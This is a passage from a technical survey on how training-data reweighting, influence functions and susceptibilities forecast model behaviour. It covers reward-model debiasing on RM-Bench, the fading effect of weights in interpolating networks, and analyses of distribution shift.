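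The full susceptibility mostly reflected how well the model fitted each value of $h$. It was negative below the middle of the range and positive above it, and it shrank toward zero during training. To isolate percolation, Hitchcock and colleagues counted only the loss at critical sites, which are sites that, given those the model has already seen, must be occupied for the path to reach the top. This restricted susceptibility was positive at every $h$ and largest at small $h$. They took this to mean that grids with smaller $h$ make percolation easier to learn.

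They tested the prediction by retraining with the values of $h$ weighted in proportion to $e^{\alpha h}$, where a negative $\alpha$ favors small $h$. They gave each model the bottom eight rows of a grid, had it fill in the rest, and measured the height of the tallest connected cluster. Models learned to produce tall clusters faster when the training data was weighted toward small $h$ and more slowly when it was weighted toward large $h$.

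So the predicted sign was right in both directions. Simpler measures gave a less clear prediction, because the loss did not consistently rise or fall with $h$ and the size of its gradient was too noisy to rank the values of $h$. But the experiment does not test the size of the effect, and the forecast required some interpretation, because the susceptibility describes a loss while the test measured how quickly the models learned to build clusters. The forecast also depended on choosing the right part of the loss. The full susceptibility changes sign in the middle of the range, so it would not have supported the forecast that smaller values of $h$ are better throughout.

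### Debiasing a reward model

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied patterning to a much larger network, a reward model. A reward model scores a language model's replies, and developers use the scores to train the language model. The reward model learns from pairs of replies in which someone has marked one as better. Because the better reply is often longer, reward models tend to overvalue length and formatting.

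The benchmark RM-Bench measures this bias by rewriting correct and wrong replies in plainer or more elaborate styles. The correct reply is more elaborate in the Easy split, the styles match in Normal, and the wrong reply is more elaborate in Hard. Wang and colleagues trained Google's Gemma 2 9B as a reward model on 74,508 preference pairs. It scored the correct reply higher in 87.6% of Easy comparisons, 70.6% of Normal ones and 42.4% of Hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

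They used the average losses on the three splits as observables and estimated the susceptibility of each to every training pair. They set the target to $d\mu = (2, -1, -2)$, to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Normal and Hard. They multiplied the pseudo-inverse of the susceptibility matrix by this target and by a strength $\alpha$ of 250 to get the change in each pair's weight. They then retrained from the original Gemma model on the reweighted pairs, with five random seeds.

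Accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points, with a standard error of 1.2. Accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0 points, and the overall score barely changed. The score on a second benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 1.4 points. SteerRM, a method that suppresses formatting features inside a trained reward model, gained at most 13.2 points on Hard, though on other reward models.

The weights did more than penalize length. Their correlation with the difference in word count was only −0.23. In a single run, Wang and colleagues replaced them with weights of similar overall size based on length alone. This raised Hard accuracy by 30.0 points but lowered Easy by 41.3 and RewardBench 2 by 9.4. They did not tune the strength of the length-based weights, so a milder version might do better.

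**The safety split.** The worst side effect was on harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. On the Easy comparisons for these requests, where the correct reply is a full answer and the wrong one is typically a short refusal, accuracy fell by 44.1 points. Wang and colleagues traced much of the fall to 2,112 training pairs of the same kind, whose preferred reply was more than twice as long as the rejected refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset, and 27% of their weights were negative. Setting their weights back to 1 and retraining reduced the fall from 44.1 to 13.3 points, without reducing the gain on Hard. These pairs are less than 3% of the data, so a small part of a reweighting can cause most of a large side effect.

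They also tried a finer target, which was to raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss by an equal amount within each kind of request. The table gives the changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Kind of request | Easy, three-part target | Hard, three-part target | Change requested by finer target | Easy, finer target | Hard, finer target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | −25.0 | +36.0 | 1.5 | −2.0 | +12.1 |
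| Code | +0.2 | +0.3 | 2.0 | −2.1 | +2.1 |
| Mathematics | −11.4 | +13.7 | 1.0 | −17.2 | +22.7 |
| Harmful requests | −6.3 | +2.9 | 1.0 | −0.9 | +0.8 |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | −44.1 | +14.2 | 1.0 | −1.7 | +9.8 |
| Overall | −14.0 | +14.2 | – | −5.6 | +10.2 |

The finer target avoided the collapse on harmless requests, but it gained less on Hard and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. All ten of its changes in accuracy have the requested sign, although some are within the noise. The relative sizes of the changes match the target poorly. The target specified twice as large a change in code as in mathematics, but accuracy on Hard rose by 2.1 points in code and 22.7 in mathematics. Accuracy is only an indirect test, because the target is defined in terms of loss. With the three-part target, one change had the wrong sign by this measure. Normal accuracy fell by 1.5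 points (standard error 0.4), although the target specified a lower Normal loss.

**Transfer to other models.** Wang and colleagues trained three other models using the data weights computed for Gemma 2 9B, without estimating new susceptibilities. With the three-part target, accuracy on Hard rose by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but only by 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, with a standard error of 1.6. The data weights therefore transfer well within a model family and weakly, if at all, to a different one. Transfer also saves computation, because estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors.

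To first order, the reweighting should change the observables by $\alpha\beta\,d\mu$. With $\beta = 300/74{,}508$, or about 0.004, the coupling $\alpha\beta$ is about 1.0. The theory therefore predicts that the loss on Hard will fall by about 2, but a reward model that gives both replies the same score has a loss of only 0.69, and the loss cannot go below zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the predicted changes are as large as the losses themselves, far outside the range where a linear approximation is reliable. They say that the theory supplies the direction of the reweighting, and that its usefulness at this strength is an empirical finding.

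The weights also show how large the change was. Their standard deviation was 0.56, which gives a chi-squared size of about 0.34, roughly the same as removing a quarter of the data. 5.3% of the weights were negative. For those pairs, Wang and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected replies and used the absolute value of the weight. This is not equivalent to using a negative weight. If the model scores the originally preferred reply 2 points higher, the swapped pair pushes the parameters $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as hard as the negative weight in the theory would.

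The target and $\alpha$ were chosen by trying several combinations and looking at the benchmark results, including RewardBench 2. The chosen combination's success is therefore weaker evidence for the theory than a single successful prediction made in advance would be. Another target from the same search, $(4, -1, -2)$ with $\alpha = 100$, raised Hard accuracy by 9.2 points.

A direct test of whether the first-order estimate predicts the size of the change in loss would compare predicted and actual changes under a reweighting small enough for the estimate to be accurate. At a tenth of the strength, the weights would have a standard deviation of about 0.06 and almost none would be negative. But if the effect shrank in proportion, accuracy on Hard would rise by only 1.4 points, not much more than the standard error of 1.2 on the reported gain. The test would probably need many more than five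 training runs, or a measure that varies less between runs.

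## Whether large neural networks respond to data weights

Reweighting can forecast a network's behavior only if the network responds to it. A network with enough parameters can fit every training example, which leaves almost no loss for a larger weight to multiply. Experiments and theorems suggest that such a network can end up nearly the same whatever the data weights. Its training sensitivity is then close to zero, so a first-order estimate predicts almost no change from reweighting.

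### Why the weights stop mattering

The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier trained on two classes that a straight boundary can separate. The classes are labeled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and the margin of example $i$ is $z_i = y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i$. The margin is positive when the classifier is right. The weighted logistic loss is $\sum_i w_i \log(1+e^{-z_i})$. Once $\theta$ separates the classes, doubling $\theta$ doubles every margin and lowers the loss on every example. The total loss therefore has no minimum, and gradient descent keeps lengthening $\theta$ forever.

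When the margins are large, the loss on an example is close to

$$w_i e^{-z_i} = e^{-(z_i - \log w_i)}.$$

A weight of 100 thus has the same effect as subtracting 4.6 from the margin. This subtraction stays fixed while the margins grow without limit, so it matters less and less. The examples with the smallest margins increasingly dominate the loss, and the direction of $\theta$ approaches that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that stays as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The tendency of gradient descent to converge toward one of the many solutions that fit the training data perfectly is called its implicit bias. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler argument for whole-number weights, which is that they amount to extra copies of an example, and copies in the same place do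 not move the maximum-margin boundary.

Suppose there is one negative example at $x = 0$ and one positive example at $x = 1$ with weight $w$. The classifier's output is $a(x-c)$, where $c$ is the boundary and $a$ is the steepness. With the exponential loss $e^{-z}$, the best boundary for a given steepness is

$$c = \frac12 - \frac{\log w}{2a}.$$

| Steepness $a$ | Boundary at $w=1$ | Boundary at $w=10$ | Boundary at $w=100$ |
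|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.270 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.385 | 0.270 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.442 | 0.385 |
| 50 | 0.500 | 0.477 | 0.454 |

The weights lose their effect slowly, because the steepness grows only with the logarithm of the number of training steps. In this example, raising the steepness from 10 to 20 takes about 150 times as many steps. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that for separable data the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks at least as fast as $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, whatever the weights. The weights change only a constant in this bound, so they can speed up or delay convergence to that direction but can't change the direction itself.

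### The experiments with cats and dogs

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) tested whether nonlinear networks behave the same way. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs, using 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs of each. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favor of cats to 256:1 in favor of dogs, each with nine random seeds. Each run lasted 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data.

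Byrd and Lipton found that early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks classified as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs there was no clear relationship. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that had the same weighting but different seeds. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the first compares majority votes over nine seeds, which removes some noise. On images from the other eight CIFAR-10 classes, which were not in the training data, the figures were 74% and 71%.

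The weights still had little effect when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, and the networks still fitted every example. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, made no difference. A penalty on large parameters (L2 regularization) restored some of the weights' effect. Batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network, also restored some of it, though Byrd and Lipton could not explain why. Removing examples of one class had a clear effect, and weighting the loss to compensate did not undo it.

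They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the more extreme weights, the share of pairs the model classified as paraphrases took more than 100 epochs to settle, whereas developers usually fine-tuned BERT for only three or four.

### A theorem about generalized reweighting

Byrd and Lipton kept each weighting fixed during training, whereas DRO keeps changing the weights. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) covers both cases. It defines generalized reweighting as any method that gives example $i$ a weight $q_i^{(t)}$ at step $t$ and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. This includes ordinary training, importance weighting, CVaR, chi-squared DRO and group DRO.

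The proof is simplest for linear regression with squared error and more parameters than examples. Each step changes the parameters by

$$\theta^{(t+1)} - \theta^{(t)} = -\eta\sum_i q_i^{(t)}\,x_i\,\big(\theta^{(t)}\cdot x_i - y_i\big),$$

which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Training can therefore reach only those parameters that differ from the starting point by such a sum. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one reachable setting fits all the examples, so every method that drives the training error to zero ends there. Zhai and colleagues prove that the error does go to zero if the learning rate is small and each weight settles at a positive value.

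For example, suppose the training inputs are $(1,0,1)$ with output 1 and $(0,1,1)$ with output 0. Training from zero ends at $\theta = (\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, \tfrac13)$ for any positive data weights, so the prediction for a new input, $(0,0,1)$, is always $\tfrac13$. The influence function for this prediction correctly gives a derivative of zero, because the loss gradient is zero on an example that the model fits exactly. A local susceptibility for this prediction is also zero, because moving the same distance in opposite directions from the solution raises the loss equally.

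Removing the second example, however, changes the prediction from $\tfrac13$ to $\tfrac12$. The prediction is constant for every positive weight on that example and jumps only when the weight reaches zero, so no derivative at the original weights can be used to predict the jump.

Zhai and colleagues extend the result to very wide, fully connected networks, which stay close to a linear approximation throughout training. Suppose two such networks start from the same parameters, and one is trained ordinarily while the other is trained with generalized reweighting. After long training with squared error, their outputs on any input of length at most 1 differ by an amount that shrinks at least as fast as $\tilde d^{-1/4}$, where $\tilde d$ is the width. This includes inputs outside the support of the training data.

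For classification with the logistic loss, they prove that linear models approach the maximum-margin direction under any method whose weights settle at positive values. The proof does not extend to wide networks without regularization, because their parameters grow without limit and the linear approximation fails. With an L2 penalty, they show that the weights can make a large difference only if the penalty also raises the training loss substantially. In regression, a penalized network whose training loss is below $\epsilon$ differs from the ordinary one by an amount at most on the order of $\sqrt\epsilon$. This bound is fairly loose, since a training loss of 0.01 allows a difference on the order of 0.1.

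The theorem does not cover networks that stop training early or networks that are not extremely wide, which can learn new features in ways that the linear approximation misses. It also requires the weights to be positive in the limit. CVaR gives zero weight to low-loss examples, so the theorem applies to it only if those weights do not stay at zero.

### Stopping early, regularizing or changing the loss

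One reply is that developers need not train until the weights stop mattering. Sagawa and colleagues' results support this, since group DRO helped far more when a strong penalty kept the networks from fitting every image. Zhai and colleagues respond that reweighting methods did not significantly beat ordinary training in larger comparisons on real applications, even with early stopping.

Byrd and Lipton raise the different objection that the strength of the penalty then determines how much the weights matter, and that there is no principled way to choose that strength. This is also a problem for forecasting. A sensitivity measured after 10 epochs may be much larger than one measured after 100, even with the same data and proposed reweighting.

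Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss function. The logistic and cross-entropy losses fall exponentially as the margin grows, so a weight amounts to subtracting a constant from the margin. They replace the exponential tail with one that falls like $1/z^\alpha$. In the two-example case with $\alpha = 1$, the best boundary is $1/(1+\sqrt w)$ at every steepness. A weight of 10 moves the boundary to 0.24, and further training does not move it back.

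They also studied a linear classifier trained on two clusters of data, one $\tau$ times as large as the other, and tested it on equal numbers from each. If the imbalance is severe enough, the maximum-margin classifier gets at least one in eight test examples wrong, however the training data is weighted. With the new loss, the error can approach zero, but the smaller cluster needs a weight of about $\tau^3$ rather than the usual density-ratio correction of $\tau$. At an imbalance of 10:1, that is a weight of about 1,000 instead of 10. So even when the loss makes the classifier respond to weights, density ratios can be the wrong weights to use.

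Wang and colleagues trained networks without regularization and continued well after the networks had fitted every training example. They trained on images of cats and dogs in a ratio of 10:1 and on a small sample of CelebA. Their weighted loss beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9 percentage points on balanced test data. Networks that fit all their training data can therefore respond to weights, but they may not do so with the standard losses.

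### Removing examples instead of reweighting them

Subsampling, which discards data until every group is the size of the smallest, avoids the problem without changing the loss. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compares it with reweighting, which keeps all the data but draws from every group equally often. The datasets are Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, a set of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. The table gives average worst-group accuracy over the four datasets, first with the best settings and then with a weak penalty and no early stopping.

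| Method | Best settings | Weak penalty, no early stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 73.5% | 64.1% |
| Reweighting groups | 78.4% | 66.4% |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 70.2% |
| Subsampling groups | 78.8% | 77.3% |

Without strong regularization, reweighting's lead over ordinary training fell from 4.9 points to 2.3, while subsampling's lead grew from 5.3 to 13.2. Idrissi and colleagues explain that the maximum-margin boundary depends only on the examples closest to it, called support vectors. Positive weights don't change which examples are support vectors, but subsampling can remove some of them. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that subsampling can help a maximum-margin classifier when the data have heavy tails.

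However, Group DRO kept most of its lead, so the weights still had an effect. This may be partly because training on the two text datasets was short (seven epochs).

Datamodels can therefore detect a dependence on the data that influence functions miss, as in the earlier example of the duplicated photograph. But if a network fits all its data, removing half of a group's examples does not show what would happen if the group kept all of them at half the weight.

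### Retraining only the last layer

A network can also fail to respond to the weights even though it has already learned the features it needs for the rare groups. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain gray. The network had learned to recognize the birds, but its last layer, which combines the learned features into a prediction, relied too much on the background.

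They therefore kept the rest of the network and fitted a new last layer to a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from each group. In their main comparison, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. A last layer has few parameters and is easy to regularize, so the balance of the data can affect this layer even when that balance would hardly affect the whole network.

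Using held-out data also matters. Refitting the last layer to a balanced part of the original training data gave accuracies of only 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the network having already fitted the rare groups' training images, which gives those images different features from new images of the same kind. When they left the rare groups out of the first stage and used them only to refit the last layer, accuracy rose to 89.0% on CelebA and stayed about the same on Waterbirds, at 89.9%.

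Last-layer retraining works only if the network has learned useful features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to misleading patterns.

Qiao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions*, use last-layer retraining to make influence functions reliable. They set aside part of the training data, for example 10%, and train the network on the rest. They then repeat three steps:

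1. Fit the last layer to the held-out examples, using the current weights and an L2 penalty.
2. Compute each held-out example's influence on the loss of every group in a separate target set, with the most emphasis on groups that have high losses.
3. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers those losses.

With the penalty, the loss is strictly convex in the last layer's parameters, so the Hessian is invertible and the influence function gives the exact derivative. The table shows worst-group accuracy for each version, including one that leaves out the Hessian and compares gradients directly.

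| Dataset | Ordinary training | Balanced last layer (Kirichenko) | Influence weights, no Hessian | Influence weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 87.5% | 92.9% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 86.3% | 87.0% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 74.7% | 78.5% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| Average | 60.8% | 81.5% | 79.4% | 82.5% |

The gain over a simple balanced last layer is modest and comes entirely from the two text datasets. Qiao and colleagues also report that their method lowers average accuracy. But the Hessian adds 3.1 points on average, good evidence that the derivatives carry useful information here. The method also tolerates bad labels, because it learns to give them little weight. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell only slightly when they flipped up to 40% of the held-out labels.

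These conditions favor using a derivative. The network has not fitted the held-out examples, the retrained model is small and convex, and the method recomputes the slope after every small step instead of extrapolating it to a large shift. The method also uses a target set with group labels, so it can measure which groups are doing badly instead of having to predict them.

### Language models and repeated fine-tuning

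Large language models usually train on most of their pretraining text about once, so they are unlikely to fit every example. Their loss also stays well above zero because many contexts have several plausible continuations. The maximum-margin argument does not apply in that case. Xu and colleagues prove that for a linear classifier, the data weights determine a unique, finite solution on the part of the data that no boundary can separate.

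Suppose a context is followed by "yes" 90% of the time and by "no" 10% of the time. Doubling the weight of the "no" examples raises the probability of "no" that minimizes the training loss from 10% to about 18%, and longer training does not reverse the change. Larger-scale experiments with data mixtures are consistent with this. Ye and colleagues could predict a language model's loss on code from the share of code in its training text.

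The problem may return when developers fine-tune a large model on a small dataset for many epochs. A long prompt rarely appears twice with different replies, so the model can memorize nearly every reply. The BERT experiment suggests that the weights still have an effect after a few epochs, but they may lose it after dozens. The number of epochs probably depends on the model and the learning rate. Developers can check the training loss on the reweighted examples, because the weights have little further effect on training once that loss is close to zero.

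The Gemma reward model changed a great deal when Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted its preference pairs, so large networks can respond to data weights during fine-tuning. But the researchers also swapped the replies in some pairs, which changes the examples themselves and can affect even a network that ignores weights.

### A small response is not evidence of robustness

Low training sensitivity does not show that the data firmly determine the behavior of a network that fits all its training examples. In Sagawa and colleagues' tests on CelebA with standard settings, group DRO's very different weights did not change worst-group accuracy, and the networks still misclassified most images in their worst group.

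Byrd and Lipton's networks show the same problem on unfamiliar inputs. After long training, the data weights had no clear effect on how the networks classified images that were neither cats nor dogs. But on a typical image of this kind, 29% of the networks trained with the same weights disagreed with the majority because they had started from different random seeds. The training data had left those answers open, and measuring the networks' sensitivity to the weights would not have revealed this.

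## Whether sensitivity to training data forecasts behavior under real shifts

Even if a first-order estimate is accurate and the network responds to its data weights, the estimate describes a model retrained on reweighted data, whereas a deployed model stays fixed while the world changes. Whether the estimate can forecast behavior in deployment depends on what real shifts are like and on whether models that are sensitive to their training data also do worse under those shifts.

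### What changes in a real shift

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky's *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits the rise in a model's average loss into three parts. Let $P$ be the training distribution and $Q$ the deployment distribution, and let $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ be the model's expected loss on input $x$ in each. A third distribution of inputs, $S$, puts most of its weight on inputs that are common in both places. Then

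$$\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_P] - \mathbb{E}_P[R_P]}_{\text{harder familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q - R_P]}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q] - \mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]}_{\text{rare or new inputs}}.$$

For example, suppose a diagnostic model moves from one hospital to another.

| Patients | Share, first hospital | Share, second hospital | Share in $S$ | Error, first hospital | Error, second hospital |
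|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults under 70 | 80% | 40% | 67% | 5% | 8% |
| Adults over 70 | 20% | 40% | 33% | 15% | 20% |
| Children | 0% | 20% | 0% | – | 60% |

The average error rises from 7% at the first hospital to 23.2% at the second. Of that rise, 1.3 percentage points come from a shift toward harder cases among familiar kinds of patients, 3.7 from a changed relation between symptoms and disease, and 11.2 from patients who were rare or absent at the first hospital. Reweighting the first hospital's test data to match the second hospital's mix of adults would forecast an error of only 10%.

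In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of decomposition to five tabular datasets. They found 169 shifts that lowered a model's accuracy by more than 8 percentage points. In 87.2% of these, a changed relation between inputs and outputs accounted for more than half of the drop (their introduction gives the share as 80%). They note that machine-learning research has concentrated on covariate shift instead. Across 60,000 method configurations, algorithms designed for robustness, including DRO, did no better than standard ones.

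The 169 shifts are a selected group, since Liu and colleagues kept only those that substantially hurt model performance. Tabular data may also be unusually prone to concept shift, because a few columns, such as those in a census record, leave out much of what determines an output such as income. A photograph of a cat, by contrast, contains nearly everything needed to label it.

A change in the relation between inputs and outputs can still be a reweighting, as with the names of soft drinks, but calculating the weights requires outputs from the new place. A developer who has only the inputs from another state can correct for a different mix of jobs but will miss a change in pay for the same job. Liu and colleagues' result therefore counts mainly against forecasts that reweight by inputs alone and audits that consider only shifts in the inputs.

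### Many small random shifts

*Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts* (Jeong and Rothenhäusler, 2024) gives a more favorable picture. It considers shifts that arise from many small, unrelated changes. For instance, when two laboratories follow the same protocol, their data still differ because of many small accidents. The paper models such shifts by dividing the probability space into $m$ equal bins and, for each new place or time, multiplying the probability of every bin by its own random weight $W_j$. Everything shifts slightly, including the relation between inputs and outputs.

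Let $\phi$ be any measurement with a finite variance, such as a person's age. When $m$ is large and sampling error is small by comparison, the shift in its average is approximately normal:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\phi] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\phi] \;\approx\; N\big(0,\ s^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\phi)\big), \qquad s^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(W)}{m\,\mathbb{E}[W]^2}.$$

Jeong and Rothenhäusler call this a distributional central limit theorem. The strength $s$ is the same for every measurement, so one can estimate it from averages known in both places and apply it to those that aren't.

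Influence functions can therefore forecast how far a fitted parameter will shift, which is about $s$ times the standard deviation of its influences. In the earlier line-fitting example, the influences on $\theta$ had a root mean square of 0.71. If the averages of other measurements typically move by 0.05 standard deviations from year to year, $\theta$ should move by about $0.05 \times 0.71 = 0.036$, and 95% of the time by less than 0.07. The forecast doesn't give the direction of the shift. Jeong and Rothenhäusler derive confidence intervals of this form for the parameters of a target population whose outputs nobody has observed.

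The range is also far narrower than the worst case that DRO guards against. A random reweighting in this model has a chi-squared divergence of about $ms^2$, and the worst reweighting of that size moves an average by up to $\sqrt{m}\,s$ standard deviations. With 100 bins and $s = 0.05$, that is half a standard deviation, ten times the typical random shift. The worst-case shift is larger because its small changes all move the average in the same direction, while random changes mostly cancel.

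The cancellation is weaker for small groups. Jeong and Rothenhäusler show that the average output within a group shifts in proportion to $1/\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the group's share of the data. If the outputs are equally noisy, the relation between inputs and outputs should therefore vary ten times as much in a group that makes up 1% of the population as in the whole population.

They looked for the predicted pattern in gene-expression data from 44 human tissues, treating each tissue as a separate population. They drew 1,000 random pairs of genes and measured how strongly the two genes in each pair varied together. With brain cortex as the target, the shifts in these measurements followed a normal distribution, as the theorem predicts. For some pairs of tissues, the measurements were also linearly related ($R^2 = 0.708$ in one case), which would occur under the model if the two populations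 shared some of their random changes. Other pairs of tissues showed no relation ($R^2 = 0.017$ in one case).

Jeong and Rothenhäusler also tested predictions of income from US census data. They trained a model on records from California, gradually added records from Puerto Rico, and measured the error in each of the other 49 states. With equal weights, or with the usual density-ratio weights for covariate shift, the error for Washington rose as they added Puerto Rican data. Their own method gave one weight to each source, chosen so that the weighted mix of about 500 occupations matched that of the target state. For Washington, this gave Puerto Rico a weight near zero, and the error stayed low. For Texas, a little Puerto Rican data helped every method, but only theirs kept the benefit when those data dominated the training set.

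This is good evidence that observed variation between populations carries information about unobserved variation. But the income experiment tests a way of choosing training data, not a forecast of how much a given model's error will rise. The theory also assumes the changes are random and numerous. A new tax law or medical guideline pushes many outcomes in the same direction, and past fluctuations may be of little use in predicting its effect. The model also can't add new inputs, since it only multiplies existing probabilities.

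### When more training data makes a model worse

Under concept shift, more training data can also make predictions worse. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, analyzed ridge regression, which fits a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. The true coefficients are a vector $\beta$ in training and $\tilde\beta$ in deployment. The scaling factor $\kappa$ is the length of $\tilde\beta$ divided by the length of $\beta$, and $\theta$ is the angle between them.

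With no data, the model predicts zero for everything. With unlimited data, it learns $\beta$ exactly. When the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the prediction errors in deployment are

$$R_0 = \kappa^2\|\beta\|^2, \qquad R_\infty = (1 - 2\kappa\cos\theta + \kappa^2)\,\|\beta\|^2.$$

Subtracting shows that unlimited data beat no data only if $\kappa\cos\theta > 1/2$. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, for large models with the penalty tuned to the training distribution, the error either only rises or only falls as data accumulate, so below the threshold every additional example makes deployment performance worse on average. If the coefficients keep their length and only rotate, the threshold is an angle of 60 degrees. If some features keep their effect and the others lose it entirely, the threshold is reached when half of the features keep theirs.

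When features differ in variance, the error can fall and then rise. A model needs more data to learn the effects of low-variance features, so a shift in those effects raises the error late in training. Nguyen and colleagues found similar patterns in simple image classifiers and in transformers that learn regression from examples in their context, where a longer context could increase the error.

The threshold is a serious problem for forecasting because $\kappa$ and $\theta$ describe how the deployment relation differs from the training relation. Two deployments can share the same training data, fitted model and influence functions and still fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The derivative correctly describes how the coefficients respond to another example, but whether that response helps depends on which side the deployment falls on, and the training data do not contain that information.

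### Extrapolating from mild shifts to severe ones

If training data isn't enough to predict how a model will behave under a shift, a developer might test the model on mild shifts and extrapolate. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) measured accuracy at increasing degrees of shift, including on NoisyMNIST, a dataset of noisy handwritten digits. The table shows averages over the three best models for each training method.

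| Degree of shift | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 97.4% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 85.2% |
| 4 | 69.6% | 60.2% |
| 6 | 23.7% | 24.2% |
| 10 | 10.9% | 12.9% |

A line through the results at degrees 0 and 2 would predict near-perfect accuracy at degree 10, but ordinary training does barely better there than guessing among ten digits. Ordinary training also goes from 9 points ahead at degree 4 to slightly behind by degree 6. A fixed model's loss is exactly linear in the mix of its test data, and these results do not contradict that, because noisy digits lie outside the support of clean ones. They do show that a flat response to small changes is weak evidence about the response to large ones.

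### An index built from influence functions

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization Analysis via Influence Function* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2021) tested more directly whether a model's sensitivity to the weights of its training domains predicts how well it will perform on a domain absent from its training data. The domains are datasets from different sources, such as photographs from several collections.

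They split a network into a feature extractor and a small final part with parameters $\gamma$. Keeping the extractor fixed, they compute how $\gamma$ would respond to a little extra weight on each domain $e$:

$$\mathrm{IF}_e = -H_\gamma^{-1}\nabla_\gamma \ell_e,$$

where $\ell_e$ is the average loss on that domain. The index is the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue of the covariance of these influences across domains,

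$$V = \ln\big\|\mathrm{Cov}_e(\mathrm{IF}_e)\big\|_2.$$

A low index means that all the domains pull the network's final layer in nearly the same direction. In ordinary training the pulls must average to zero, so each pull is then small and the same final layer suits every domain. Since the scale of $V$ depends on the model and the data, Ye and colleagues compare it with a baseline computed after randomly reshuffling the examples among the domains. They propose that a model with a low index and high accuracy on held-out data should do well on other domains.

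In one of their simplified cases, the output is $y = x_1 + \text{noise}$, with a noise variance of 1. A second feature, $x_2$, is $y$ plus more noise, whose variance $\sigma^2$ differs by domain. If $\sigma^2$ is 0.5 in one training domain and 1.5 in the other, ordinary training gives both features a coefficient of 0.5, and the index is about −3.5. A model that uses only $x_1$ would have an index of minus infinity, which indicates the greatest possible stability.

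Suppose instead that $\sigma^2$ is 1 in both training domains. Ordinary training produces the same coefficients, but the index is minus infinity for this model too. In a deployment where $\sigma^2$ is 9, the model's mean squared error rises from 0.5 to 2.5, while a model that uses only $x_1$ has an error of 1 everywhere. This deployment violates Ye and colleagues' stated assumption that features with a stable relation to the output across the training domains keep that relation in all other domains. They consider it unrealistic to expect a model to avoid features that never varied across the training domains.

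Their main experiments used Colored MNIST, an artificial task in which a network tells low digits from high ones. A quarter of the labels are wrong, so a network that uses only shape can reach 75% accuracy. In most of the training domains, color agrees with the label more often than shape does, but this agreement can reverse in other domains. They trained networks with two methods that penalize differences between domains, at five penalty strengths, with 400 networks for each. The correlation between the index and accuracy in the worst possible domain ranged from −0.84 to −0.98.

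Those correlations are high, but they come from a task built around one unstable feature that visibly varies during training. The networks also differed mainly in the strength of a penalty designed to make domains alike. A stronger penalty should both lower the index and reduce the use of color, so the penalty may partly explain the correlations.

The test on real photographs is much less convincing. Ye and colleagues trained on three of the four collections in the VLCS dataset and kept the fourth for the final test. Mixup, one of the methods they compared, trains on blends of examples.

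| Method | Index compared with reshuffled baseline | Accuracy on familiar collections | Accuracy on new collection | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | About equal | 83.3% | 62.8% | 20.6 |
| Mixup | About equal | 84.2% | 63.9% | 20.3 |
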